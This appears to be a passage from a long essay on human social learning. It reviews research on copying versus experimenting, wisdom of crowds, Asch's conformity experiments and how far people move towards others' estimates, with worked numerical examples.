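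People seem to learn fairly well from others whose rewards differ somewhat from their own. In *Humans Flexibly Integrate Social Information Despite Interindividual Differences in Reward* (2024), Alexandra Witt and colleagues had participants search for rewards alongside others whose rewards were similar but not identical to theirs. An option that was good for one person was therefore promising for the others, but not certain to be good for them. In the model that best described participants' choices, people treat others' results as the same kind of evidence as their own, but noisier. This strategy also outperformed the alternatives in evolutionary simulations. Participants used others' results partly in place of their own exploration, which is sensible when those results narrow the search but don't show which option is best for them.

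If there are only two options and the one that is best for others is worst for you, you should do what the minority does, assuming that most of the others have found what is best for them. *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?* sets out this logic. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016) tested it with money at stake in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*. Participants who had reason to think they were in the same situation as the people they observed tended to follow the majority, and those who had reason to think they were in a different one followed the minority just as strongly. Participants who had no idea whether the others were in the same situation ignored them, although they had no other information. This cost them nothing if both cases were equally likely, but it would be a mistake in a village where most people grow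 the same crop on similar land.

Finally, opinions are less useful when people have copied them from one another. Suppose five neighbours, each judging alone, would answer a yes-or-no question correctly 67 percent of the time. Their majority answer is right about 80 percent of the time if all five judge independently, but only 67 percent of the time if four of them repeat what the fifth said. A farmer who is right 75 percent of the time on her own should therefore adopt the majority answer if the neighbours judged independently, but trust her own judgment if they copied. The two kinds of group can look alike from the outside, so it helps to ask people how they know.

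### The individual's interest and the group's

At the stable point in Rogers's model, our farmer does equally well whether she experiments or copies, but experimenting helps others because it gives later copiers up-to-date information. With the numbers in the table, the village does best when about 47 percent of people copy. When people each do what is best for themselves, the share rises to 74 percent and the village loses the whole gain from copying.

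Biologists call this kind of problem the producer–scrounger game, which Christopher Barnard and Richard Sibly described in 1981 with flocks of house sparrows in mind. Producers search for food. Scroungers watch the producers and join them when they find some. Suppose that in a flock of ten, each producer finds 20 seeds an hour, eats 8 before the scroungers arrive, then shares the other 12 equally with all of them. A lone scrounger among nine producers gets 54 seeds an hour, while each producer gets 14. More birds therefore start scrounging, until the flock has five producers and five scroungers, and every bird gets 10 seeds. If all ten had searched, they would have had 20 each.

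Plain imitators, whom Boyd and colleagues call "information scroungers", take nothing from the people they copy. A sparrow that joins a find eats food the finder could have had, but a farmer who copies her neighbour's dose leaves his harvest unchanged. In Rogers's model, an individual learner gets 0.70 however many people copy. The harm is that too few people run trials. Economists would call a trial a public good, and the usual remedy is to pay for it. If the village taxed everyone equally to give each experimenter 0.13, the share of copiers would settle at 47 percent and everyone would end up with about 0.76 after tax.

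Economic models of repeated choice predict the same shortage. According to the review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, rational players who can see the results of others' choices explore less and wait for someone else to take the risk, so the group explores less than would be best for it. In several experiments, participants did explore less in groups than alone, but the overall evidence is mixed.

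How well individual learners check their results may matter as much as how many of them there are. Whitaker, Quillien and Zhao (2026), in *An Evolutionary Model of Recombination in Social Learning*, simulated populations of 200 agents that pieced together a hidden nine-digit string. The population learned almost all of the string when individual learners kept only correct guesses, but stalled at about 80 percent when they kept every guess, whatever the social learners did. Social learners who combined other agents' fragments sped up progress and helped the population recover after the string changed, but they did not raise the final level of knowledge.

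A person can have a reason to investigate even when copying would serve her equally well, because others will benefit if she reports what she finds. If a farmer runs a trial but then announces the popular dose instead of her own result, other farmers learn nothing from the trial.

### Does influence make groups less accurate?

If people need independent opinions to learn from, letting them see one another's answers might make the group less accurate. Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested this in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011). They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions about Swiss geography and crime. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, some students saw no one else's answers, some saw the group's average, and some saw every other member's estimate.

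When students saw others' estimates, their own estimates moved closer together, but the group's average did not become more accurate. The truth was also more likely to lie near the edge of the group's range of answers, or outside it, which would mislead an outsider relying on that range. The students nevertheless became more confident.

Despite the title, these results do not show that influence made individual students worse. For any set of estimates,

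average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the estimates

In the earlier example, two people guessed 490 and 520 kg for a 500 kg load. Their squared errors average 250, which is the squared error of their average guess (25) plus the variance of their guesses (225). If they move towards each other, to 500 and 510, their average guess is still 505, but their average squared error drops to 50. When estimates converge without changing the group's average, the typical member gets closer to the truth. However, the spread of opinions becomes a worse guide to how uncertain the group is, and members are misled if they take their agreement as fresh evidence.

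Seeing other people's answers can also make a group's average estimate more accurate. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola put people into online networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar. Participants gave an estimate and then revised it twice, each time after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one central person was connected to everybody else.

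When everyone had equal influence, estimates converged as they had in Zurich, but the group's average also moved towards the truth, because people with more accurate first estimates tended to revise them less. If the load weighs 500 kg and Ama guesses 510 and Kofi 560, their average is 535. If Ama then keeps her guess and Kofi moves halfway towards it, the average improves to 522.5. In the centralised networks, the group moved towards the central person's estimate, which helped when that estimate lay in the direction of the truth and did harm otherwise. Spreading influence more evenly therefore preserved an improvement that reducing it altogether would have lost.

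Both studies used questions with fixed answers, but Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019), in *Social learning strategies regulate the wisdom and madness of interactive crowds*, changed the right answer partway through. They analysed data from 699 people who chose among three slot machines for 70 rounds, alone or in groups. Group members could see how many of the others had chosen each machine in the previous round, but not what they had won. For the first 40 rounds, one machine was good and two were poor. In round 41, without warning, one of the poor machines became the best of the three. The experimenters also varied how hard it was to tell the machines apart.

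The effect of being in a group depended on this difficulty:

| Difficulty | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | No clear advantage over people playing alone | Larger groups did better |
| Moderate | Groups did better than people playing alone | Groups briefly did worse, and larger groups were more likely to stay with the old machine |
| Hard | Larger groups did very slightly better | Larger groups did very slightly worse |

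To explain the pattern, Toyokawa and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to others' choices and how strongly each conformed. The weight rose with the size of the group. The strength of conformity, the exponent f in the formula for conformist transmission, averaged about 1.65 in the easy version and 3.0 in the moderate one. When people found it hard to judge the machines for themselves, those who followed the crowd followed it more strongly, which made it harder for the group to abandon a machine that was no longer the best.

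In simulations where agents gave others' choices a high weight and also conformed strongly, whole groups settled on one machine almost regardless of how good it was. Real groups never did this. Participants gave others' choices an average weight of only about 0.3, and some avoided the popular machine or chose at random. Their reluctance to copy helped protect their groups, whether or not each of them would have won more by copying. Toyokawa and colleagues note that evolutionary models tend to predict more copying than they observed.

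Together, the three studies suggest that social influence is most dangerous when a few people have most of it or when the right answer may change. Seeing many people's estimates of a fixed quantity is more likely to help than to hurt if those people have similar influence.

### Separating your impression from your belief

Using others' opinions makes a person's own answers more accurate but less informative for everybody else. One proposal is to keep two answers. In *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017), Gregory Lewis distinguishes a person's credence "by my lights" from her credence "all things considered". The first is how likely something seems to her from the evidence and arguments she has examined herself. The second also takes into account what other people think, and is the one she should act on. Michael Aird's essay *Independent Impressions* (2021) recommends forming and reporting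 both, and saying which is which.

Suppose 25 farmers take turns predicting whether the rains will come early. Each has one private sign that is right 67 percent of the time. If each announces only the answer she would act on, an information cascade begins as soon as one answer leads by two. Later farmers then repeat that answer whatever their own signs show, so the others learn nothing about those signs. The final speaker is right about 80 percent of the time, and adding a thousand more farmers would hardly help. If each farmer also announces what her sign showed, everyone can follow the majority of all 25 signs, which is right about 96 percent of the time.

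Farmers can do this without giving up accuracy. Our farmer can say, "My own sign points to late rains, but given what the rest of you saw, I'm planting early." Advice to think independently would instead have her follow her own sign and plant late.

The same separation prevents double counting when people estimate a quantity. Suppose five people each make their own estimate, with independent errors of about 10 kg. If they report those estimates, the average has a typical error of 4.5 kg. If each person after the first instead reports the midpoint between her own estimate and the previous report, every later report includes part of the first person's estimate. The average of the five reports then gives that estimate a weight of 39 percent instead of 20, and the typical error rises to 5.0 kg.

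The proposal depends on people being able to tell the two answers apart. A person's impression is most reliable as independent evidence when they write it down before hearing other people's, since nobody can completely set aside an answer they have already heard. But settling on an answer first, as some of Deutsch and Gerard's students and Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's participants did, can make people use others' answers less. Keeping two answers reduces accuracy unless people are willing to act on the second one.

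Sharing first impressions is not always better than sharing revised opinions. In Becker and colleagues' networks, the revised estimates were more accurate than the first ones because how far people moved revealed something about their accuracy. Listeners who hear only first impressions miss that information. If people report both answers, listeners get it and can also see how much of an apparent consensus comes from people who looked for themselves.

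## Do conformity experiments show that people follow others too much?

Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments are the most famous evidence that people follow others too much, but they show more about whether people will contradict a group aloud than about how well they learn from one. Three quarters of his participants agreed at least once with a group that was plainly wrong. Most of their answers were correct, though, and many of those who yielded did not believe what they were saying.

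### What Asch's students did

In the main experiment, Asch brought a male college student into a classroom, usually with six to nine others, for what looked like a test of visual judgment. The experimenter showed them one vertical line and then three more, and they took turns calling out which of the three matched the first. The lines stayed in view until everyone had answered.

All the others were confederates, students who had agreed beforehand to give certain answers. The real participant sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone before he spoke. In 12 of the 18 rounds, called the critical trials, the confederates all chose the same wrong line, which was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. In the other six they answered correctly, to seem trustworthy. They did not argue with the participant or act surprised at his answers.

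The 123 students who faced a group got 36.8 percent of the critical trials wrong, compared with 0.7 percent for 37 students who judged the lines without hearing anyone else. Of the 123, 29 (24 percent) never yielded, six yielded every time, and the median student yielded three times out of twelve. Asch's earlier report, *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments* (1951), gave similar figures, with 68 percent of answers correct and 26 percent of participants never yielding.

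More than half of the people who yielded had done so by the second critical trial, and very few who held out through the first half gave in later. When Asch gave another 19 students three times as many critical trials, their error rate hardly rose as the session went on.

He also varied the size of the group and the way participants answered. The figures for group size and for the dissenter come from his article in Scientific American:

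| What the participant faced | Wrong answers on critical trials |
|---|---|
| Nobody else's answers | 0.7% |
| One confederate | 3.6% |
| Two confederates | 13.6% |
| Three confederates | 31.8% |
| Fifteen confederates | 31.2% |
| The usual group | 36.8% |
| The usual group, with a promise to check all answers with a ruler afterwards | 36.7% |
| The usual group, but the participant wrote his answers down | 12.5% |
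| A majority, plus one dissenter who chose an even worse line | 9% |

A partner who gave the right answers cut errors to about a quarter of the usual level. If he joined the majority after six trials, participants began yielding to it about as often as if they had never had a partner. If he instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, they yielded more than when he was there but less than when he joined the majority.

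### Why people yielded or held out

Asch interviewed each participant straight afterwards. Some who had yielded had decided that the group was right. One 20-year-old who yielded ten times said that his own choice often still looked best, "but I figured they were right". Others still believed what they saw but could not bear to stand out. "It takes a lot of nerve to go in opposition to them," one said. A very few seemed unaware that they had yielded.

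The students who held out also differed in what they believed. Many had doubts but recovered their confidence. Others thought the group was probably right, but reported what they saw because the experimenter had asked them to. Some of the students who yielded, meanwhile, gave wrong answers without changing their beliefs. The number of wrong answers therefore doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

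Asch asked 94 participants whether, when they disagreed with the group, they had felt that a ruler would prove them right. Among those who never yielded, 87 percent said yes, compared with 41 percent of those who yielded eight to eleven times. Confidence clearly went with independence, but we can't tell from the interviews which came first. People who have just given in may also play down how sure they were. Participants certainly underreported how often they had yielded, by about four answers on average, and some who had yielded ten times reported only two. Asch thought this was mostly because they were reluctant to admit it.

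### What should someone who only wants to be right do?

Suppose that you and seven others each misjudge these lines 0.7 percent of the time, like the students who judged alone. You think line A matches, and the other seven all say B. If everyone is honest and judges independently, it is hundreds of trillions of times more likely that you are wrong than that the other seven all made the same mistake. Even with only two people against you, the odds would be almost 300 to one that you are wrong.

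On these assumptions you should yield every time, so Asch's students gave the group far too little weight. Most of the students also believed roughly what these assumptions say. According to Asch, they generally didn't question the others' ability or good faith, and they thought the others had each reached the unanimous answer independently.

The calculation changes if you suspect that someone told the others to answer wrongly. You should keep your answer if you think this is more likely than the 0.7 percent chance that you made a mistake. If you think there is a 5 percent chance that they were told to answer wrongly, you should be nearly 90 percent sure that you are right.

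You can also look again, which makes a simple slip less likely. Slips can't explain several disagreements, so something more lasting must be wrong with you or the group. You may need glasses, or have misunderstood the instructions. If you put the chance of a problem like that at 1 in 1,000 and the chance that the group is part of a trick at 1 in 20, you should be about 98 percent sure of your own answers. If you think the two are equally likely, you have no reason to prefer your own answers. A student in the early 1950s who had never heard of an experiment like this might reasonably have thought a trick very unlikely. Asch also left out the few participants who became sure there was a trick, and they had the best reason to stick to their own answers.

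This reasoning helps explain why a truthful partner made such a difference. Two people are unlikely to share the same unnoticed problem with their eyesight, so even someone who cared only about accuracy should have become much more confident. The effect of the dissenter who chose an even worse line is harder to explain this way, because he didn't support the participant's answer. He did show that people in the room could misjudge a line, but he probably also made disagreeing less uncomfortable.

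It also matters whether the others answered independently, not just honestly. Many participants wondered whether the others were following the first speaker. If you were certain of that, the seven answers would count as one, with the same weight as yours. But if you thought it only 50 percent likely, the odds would still be two to one that you were wrong. Suspecting that the others copied is therefore a weak reason to hold out, unless you have looked at the lines more carefully than the first speaker did. In the interviews, some participants who held out said that this suspicion had strengthened their resolve, but some who yielded had suspected the same thing.

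### Why the error rate can't measure over-reliance

Holding out was a mistake by the ideal benchmark, which assumes that the others are honest and reason well, but yielding was a mistake by the empirical benchmark, which depends on how often the others were actually right. The benchmarks give opposite results because Asch decided in advance how often the group would be right. A participant who always followed the group would have scored 6 out of 18, but would have scored almost perfectly in a room of seven honest students. To find out whether people generally rely on others too much, an experimenter has to show them real people's answers, or at least answers that are right about as often.

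On the six trials where the group answered correctly, participants in groups made 3 errors in 738 judgments, compared with 6 in 222 for students judging alone. These error counts are too small to show that the group helped, but Asch's main result leaves these trials out and counts only those where following the group led to a wrong answer.

Participants also had to answer in public. When 14 students wrote their answers down instead, the error rate fell by about two thirds, although the confederates still spoke aloud. People who believed the group would have written the group's answer too, so much of the yielding in the main experiment probably happened because others were listening. Even the written answers were not fully private, since nearly all these students expected the experimenter to compare them with the group's. On the other hand, the partitions that Deutsch and Gerard put between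 their participants had a much smaller effect. The share of yielding that reflected a real change of mind is therefore very uncertain.

Finally, most answers did not follow the group. Participants gave the right answer on 63 percent of the critical trials, and 95 percent of them resisted the group at least once. Psychology textbooks seldom mention this. According to the British Psychological Society, a researcher named Griggs reviewed 20 textbooks and found that 14 gave the percentage of answers that followed the group, while only one gave the larger percentage that did not. Sixteen mentioned that three quarters of participants yielded at least once, but none mentioned that 95 percent resisted at least once.

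It would also be wrong to call the effect small. Efferson and colleagues point out that the near-zero error rate of people judging alone is a compelling baseline for testing whether the group had any influence.

### Later experiments, and paying for the right answer

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 studies from 17 countries that repeated the line experiment. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and that conformity tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people put more emphasis on belonging to a group, than in individualist ones.

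Differences in how well people judge lines do not easily explain either pattern. The task did not become easier after the 1950s, but Americans may have become more willing to disagree in public, or students may have become more suspicious of psychologists, which would be a good reason to trust their own eyes. Comparisons between countries are ambiguous in the same way, because people in collectivist countries may feel more pressure to agree or may trust what others tell them more.

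Conformity also depends on who the others are. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a 2019 replication by Ušto and colleagues with 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Fifty-nine percent conformed at least once, and the students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. Members of one's own group are not obviously better at judging the length of a line, so this looks more like a wish to fit in than a use of evidence. In another replication, however, Lalancette and Standing got mixed results with a more ambiguous task than Asch's, according to *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*.

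If people yield mainly to avoid standing out, paying them for correct answers should make them yield less. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) tested this with 210 participants, each facing five confederates. Without payment, participants answered wrongly 33 percent of the time, close to Asch's result seventy years earlier. With payment, they answered wrongly 25 percent of the time. The reward was one franc per correct answer, according to FORRT's *Conformity*, a teaching text on classic experiments.

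Someone who sincerely believes the group is right has no reason to change his answer when money depends on it. The drop from 33 to 25 percent therefore suggests that some of the unpaid participants knew they were giving a wrong answer. The remaining errors are harder to interpret, since some people may have believed the group and others may have thought a franc too little to make up for the embarrassment of disagreeing. This payment depended only on a participant's own answers, unlike Deutsch and Gerard's theatre tickets, which went to whole groups and increased yielding.

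Participants also conformed on political statements, at a rate of 38 percent, so the effect is not limited to trivial questions about lines. This result can't show that people conformed too much, however, because there is often no correct answer to compare political opinions with.

Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for social approval and the "Big Five" personality traits. Only one of these, openness, was convincingly related to conformity. People who held out against the group were not noticeably more intelligent than those who gave in, even though holding out was the right thing to do. With about two hundred participants, the experiment could have missed weak relationships.

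### The case that yielding is a real failure

Even so, it is worrying that people got a third of their answers wrong on a task that almost nobody gets wrong alone. The calculation with seven honest judges treats your own view of the lines as one vote among eight, but you know how clearly you can see them, and you can keep looking. In Scientific American, Asch described making the difference between the lines larger and larger, hoping to reach a point at which everyone would reject the majority's answer, but he never reached one. Some participants still yielded when the difference was seven inches, and it is hard to believe that their own eyesight was the most likely source of the error.

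The payment experiment strengthens this case because participants gave up money when they yielded to the group. Groups outside the laboratory also sometimes coordinate on a falsehood or repeat one person's mistake, which strengthens it further. Someone who can't stick to a plain observation for twenty minutes among strangers may be even more likely to yield to colleagues they will see again the next day.

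Conforming also harms other people. Asch argued that agreement is useful only if each person contributes what they have seen for themselves. If our farmer sees disease in the pineapples but calls the crop healthy because six neighbours did, the next person to speak has heard seven people call it healthy instead of six. The harm is the same whether she has changed her mind or is only going along.

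These are good reasons to think that people lost out by yielding, but they don't show that people ignore their own evidence in favour of other people's. In another of Asch's experiments, 18 students judged which of two lines was longer while the majority gave the wrong answer. The students went wrong 57 percent of the time when the lines differed by a quarter of an inch, and 26 percent when they differed by three quarters. They yielded less when their own evidence was clearer, as one would expect if they were weighing both sources.

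Asch's results are therefore compatible with people under-using social information when nobody is watching. Someone can repeat a group's answer aloud too readily and still be too slow to learn from it in private. For example, our farmer might praise the heavy fertilizer dose at every village meeting without ever seriously considering that her neighbours could be right about it.

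## How far do people move towards another person's estimate?

When people see a stranger's estimate and revise their own in private, they usually move about a third of the way towards it. Most of them would be more accurate if they moved halfway.

Psychologists study this with a procedure called the judge–advisor system. A participant, the "judge", estimates some quantity, sees the estimate of another person, the "advisor", and then gives a final answer. The judge normally works alone at a computer and often earns money for accuracy, so she has little reason to agree or disagree just to impress others. The advisor's estimate is usually a real person's honest attempt, whereas Asch's confederates gave wrong answers on purpose. However, *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* points out that in the vast majority of these studies the advisors were not trying to help anyone,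 so their estimates were seldom advice in the everyday sense.

### The weight of advice

Researchers measure how far the judge moves with a simple ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose our farmer first thinks a field needs 100 kg of fertilizer. A stranger's estimate is 140 kg, and she settles on 112. She has moved 12 kg out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 12/40, or 0.30. It would have been 0 if she had stayed at 100, 0.5 if she had gone to 120, and 1 if she had adopted 140.

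The ratio becomes unstable when the two estimates are close together. If the stranger had said 102, a change of a single kilogram would count as 0.5, and a farmer who wrote 105 just because it is a round number would get a weight of 2.5. If the stranger had said 100, the formula would divide by zero. Researchers have to drop such cases, which made up 2.33 percent of the answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how people with schizophrenia take advice. Many also drop weights below 0 or above 1, because the final answer then falls outside the range between the two estimates.

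Agreement can also make people more confident, which the ratio doesn't measure. A farmer who hears an estimate of 101 will hardly change her own, but she may become much surer of it. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* therefore proposes measuring changes in the probabilities people assign to each possible answer, as well as changes in their best guess.

### The first experiments

In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave people low, medium or high levels of training on a judgment task. They then stopped giving participants feedback and offered them advice from people with either more or less training. Participants moved about 20 to 30 percent of the way towards the advice. They moved further when the advisor had more training than they did, and how much further depended on the size of the gap.

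Even highly trained participants took some advice from novices. Harvey and Fischer attributed this to a reluctance to reject help completely, but it would also make sense for accuracy alone, since a less accurate person's estimate still deserves some weight if their errors are independent of one's own. Politeness better explains why people take advice that has nothing to add. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, perhaps to share the responsibility for a mistake. People may therefore give advice some of its weight for reasons that have little to do with learning from it.

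Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger introduced the term "egocentric discounting", now the usual name for the habit of favouring one's own opinion. Their paper *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) reports three studies that measured how much weight people gave to advice and a fourth that measured how much they would pay for it. Participants gave good advice more weight than poor advice, but they discounted both. They also formed opinions of their advisors quickly, and an advisor could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

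A later series of experiments shows how much accuracy people gained from moving only part of the way. In the first, reported in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 Israeli students to date 15 historical events from the past 300 years, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again, with their own first answer and another student's, and gave a final answer. A computer had drawn the other student's answer at random from 50 collected in an earlier study. Students earned one shekel, then worth about 30 US cents, for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

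The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students had an average below 0.5. Yaniv also compared the half of the students whose first answers were more accurate with the other half:

| | Weight of advice | Average error before advice | Average error after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate half | 0.20 | 46.3 years | 38.9 years |
| Less accurate half | 0.33 | 66.0 years | 50.7 years |
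| All students | 0.27 | 56.2 years | 44.8 years |

Seeing one answer from a random fellow student cut the average error by a fifth, even though most students gave it little weight. To see how much more they could have gained, Yaniv calculated with hindsight how much weight on the other student's answer would have brought each estimate closest to the truth. These weights averaged 0.44, which was 0.17 more than the students had used. Adding 0.17 to the weight in every case would have reduced errors by only another 3 to 6 percent, too little to rule out chance. Yaniv concluded that considering a second opinion at all matters much more than weighting it exactly.

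That calculation probably understates the loss. If a student ignored the advice on one question and adopted it completely on another, adding 0.17 leaves the first answer far from a compromise and pushes the second past the advice. Averaging every time would have fixed both problems and, if the errors were independent and bell-shaped, reduced the average error to about 37 years instead of 44.8. The real figure would be somewhat higher than 37 because students at one university are likely to share some mistaken ideas about history.

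Moving towards another number helps only if the number contains new information. In Yaniv's third experiment, the computer created "advice" by shifting each student's first answer up or down by a fixed number of years. Half of these shifts were towards the truth and half were away from it. The 76 students gave the advice weights of around 0.3, as if it came from a person, and their average error barely fell, from 65.6 to 63.4 years.

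Yaniv also tested whether people discount advice more when it is far from their own view. In his second experiment, 48 students saw real answers that were on average 24, 50 or 94 years from their own. The more accurate half discounted answers more the further away they were, giving them weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17. This is reasonable for someone who knows the subject, because an answer far from a good estimate is probably a bad one. The less accurate half showed little sign of discounting distant answers more, with weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49. Their errors fell by 27 percent, compared with 6 percent for the more accurate half.

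### What an average of 0.3 can hide

Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009) pointed out that the average weight people give to advice can hide a mixture of responses, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* describes a pattern with three peaks, in which people often don't move at all, occasionally split the difference and sometimes switch entirely to the advice.

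Yaniv's first experiment fits this description. Students gave the advice a weight of about 0.3 or less in 58 percent of cases, around one half in 20 percent, and about 0.7 or more in 22 percent. The average weight was 0.27, but hardly anyone moved by about that much. For the average to be that low, students in the largest group must have moved less than a tenth of the way towards the advice on average.

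The mixture matters because the habits differ in what they cost. Suppose two equally good judges have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 kg:

| How the judge uses the advice | Average weight | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own estimate | 0 | 10.0 kg |
| Always moves 30 percent of the way | 0.3 | 7.6 kg |
| Always averages | 0.5 | 7.1 kg |
| Always switches | 1 | 10.0 kg |
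| Keeps her own half the time, averages 40 percent of the time, switches 10 percent of the time | 0.3 | 8.8 kg |

The mixture has the same average weight as always moving 30 percent of the way, but gets only half the benefit. Switching to the answer of an equally accurate stranger is no better than ignoring it, because it replaces one person's error with another's. Urging everyone to move a bit further would therefore do little good. Persuading people who ignore advice or adopt it whole to average the two estimates instead would help more.

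Choosing one estimate can work better than averaging when one person is much more accurate than the other. Bednarik and Schultze describe Soll and Larrick's model, in which the better method depends on how much the two people differ in ability, how often the judge can tell who is better, and how much the two people's information overlaps. In the earlier example, the two people's typical errors are 10 kg and 20 kg, and averaging gives a typical error of 11.2 kg. The judge has to pick the right person about 88 percent of the time for choosing to do better than averaging. If she is right three times out of four, her typical error is 12.5 kg. People who choose may have good reasons, but they need to be very good at telling who knows more.

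Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) model the use of advice as two steps. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then, if compromising, decides how far to move. Pooled data from 49 experiments, with over 100,000 revised estimates, suggest that compromise is the most common response overall and complete adoption is fairly rare. But the experiments vary a great deal, and in some, people ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

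### The average across studies

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 129 separate samples with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39, with a margin of error of less than 0.03. This is higher than the 0.2 to 0.3 that researchers had long quoted, partly because the meta-analysis includes studies in which participants had special reasons to take advice.

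The description of the advisor made the most difference to how far participants moved. They moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the description suggested it was poor, 37 percent when the description was neutral, and 48 percent when it suggested the advice was good. Good advice should often get much more than half the weight, so an average of 48 percent can fall well short of the ideal. For example, some of these studies showed participants the average estimate of several earlier participants. If our farmer sees the average of four people who are each as accurate as she is, and everyone's errors are independent, she should move 80 percent of the way towards it.

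How far people moved also depended on the kind of question. When the advisor was described neutrally, people moved 35 percent of the way on questions with one definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55 percent on uncertain or subjective ones, such as sales forecasts or ratings of a service. The 35 percent figure is more relevant here, because it is hard to show that people under-use advice when there is no clear right answer.

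Bailey and colleagues found no effect of age, gender or how individualist a country's culture is. The result for age applies mainly to younger and middle-aged adults. Only two studies included anyone under 18, and only one included people over 65, who gave advice on rental prices a weight of 0.58, compared with 0.43 for students. The result for culture differs from that of the line-judging experiments, in which people in collectivist countries yielded more often. Culture may affect how willing people are to disagree in front of others more than how much they learn from them in private, but this is only a guess, because the two kinds of experiment differ in many other ways.

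The average may be slightly too high. The pattern of results suggested that some studies with low weights were missing, perhaps because they were never published. Correcting for this lowered the estimate for neutrally described advisors to 0.36. The average is precise, but it covers very different situations. Chance differences between samples explained less than 1 percent of the variation in results, so the next experiment could well give a figure other than 0.39.

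Morin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by counting experiments instead of averaging them. In all 40 experiments they tabulated, from 17 publications, the weight of advice was below 0.5 in at least one condition, usually the baseline. An experiment could meet this criterion even if people took plenty of advice in its other conditions, but the baseline is normally the simplest case, in which participants know only that the advisor is another participant. Morin and colleagues add that paying people for accuracy tends to reduce the discounting of advice but does not eliminate it.

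### Being unsure, and hearing from someone who is sure

People move further when they have good reason to. In an experiment that Lieke Hofmans and Wouter van den Bos published in 2025, participants estimated what percentage of the mushrooms in an imaginary forest were blue. They saw a sample of 5 or 45 mushrooms and gave an estimate. Then they saw the estimate of an earlier participant, who had looked at a different sample from the same forest and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The experimenters chose estimates that were 15 to 18 percentage points from the participant's own, so that distance would not affect the results.

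In *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty*, Hofmans and van den Bos (2025) report that 64 adolescents and 68 adults gave another person's estimate an average weight of 0.37. The weight was about 0.12 lower when participants had more evidence of their own (45 mushrooms instead of 5), and it rose by about 0.16 with each step in the other person's confidence. Participants gave the other person's estimate at least as much weight as their own only when they had little evidence and the other person was highly confident. Adolescents responded somewhat less than adults to differences in their own certainty and in the other person's confidence.

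These adjustments went in the right direction, but participants adjusted much too little for how much evidence they had themselves. In the paper's simplest model, the other person has seen 25 mushrooms, midway between 5 and 45. A participant who has seen 45 should then give the other estimate a weight of about 25/70, or 0.36, and one who has seen 5 should give it about 25/30, or 0.83. The actual weights were roughly 0.31 and 0.43. People with a lot of evidence gave the other estimate about the right weight, while people with very little gave it about half the weight they should have.

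A companion paper, Hofmans and van den Bos (2025), *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex*, adds an online version with 101 people, who gave an average weight of 0.34. In the model that best fitted their answers, a typical participant treated 5 mushrooms as if they were 140 and 45 as if they were 180, so people hardly distinguished between a tiny sample and a decent one once they had formed an opinion. The model also included a separate tendency to keep the first estimate without considering the other person's, and this tendency weakened as the other person's confidence rose. This is more evidence that average weights are low partly because people sometimes ignore advice instead of weighing it.

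Both papers leave out participants who ignored the other estimate on more than 70 percent of trials, so the averages describe people who were at least sometimes willing to move. If the 15 people left out of the online experiment had an average weight of 0.1, including them would lower the overall figure from 0.34 to 0.31.

### Could low weights be right?

The judge knows something about how she reached her own estimate and almost nothing about the stranger, so her caution about the stranger's estimate might be correct rather than a bias.

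This is partly right. Suppose our farmer knows that her typical error is 10 kg, and thinks the stranger's is equally likely to be 5 kg or 20 kg. If their errors are independent, the best weight on his estimate is only 0.32, because his possible large errors count for more than his possible small ones. The best weights also average less than one half when people know only their own accuracy, as an earlier example showed. If half of them had typical errors of 5 kg and half had typical errors of 20 kg, the average would be 0.38, close to what experiments find.

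But this argument also implies that the right weight depends on how accurate a person is. The accurate half of that population should give a stranger's estimate a weight of about 0.11, and the inaccurate half should give it 0.65. So if people were merely being careful, the less accurate ones would give the advice more weight than their own estimates.

In Yaniv's first experiment, judges and advisors came from the same population of students, and Yaniv measured the accuracy of both. The advisors were if anything slightly better, with an average error of 49.6 years compared with 56.1 for the judges. If the errors were bell-shaped and independent, the more accurate half of the judges should have given the advice a weight of about 0.47 and the less accurate half about 0.64. They gave it 0.20 and 0.33. Differences in ability explain why the more accurate judges took less advice than the less accurate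 ones, but not why both groups took so little.

Participants in the second experiment came closer to the best weights, but still gave the other person's estimate slightly too little weight. If the earlier students were about as accurate as the new ones, the best weights were roughly 0.33 for the more accurate half and 0.62 for the less accurate half. The average weights they used were 0.26 and 0.49, so a good part of the discounting in the more accurate group was justified. With 30 students in one experiment and 48 in the other, it is hard to know which result is more typical.

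Telling people how good the advisor is would be better still. Yaniv and Kleinberger did this indirectly in their first study by revealing the correct answer after each question, so participants could track the advisor's accuracy and their own. They discounted the advice about as much as participants in Yaniv's first experiment, who got no such feedback.

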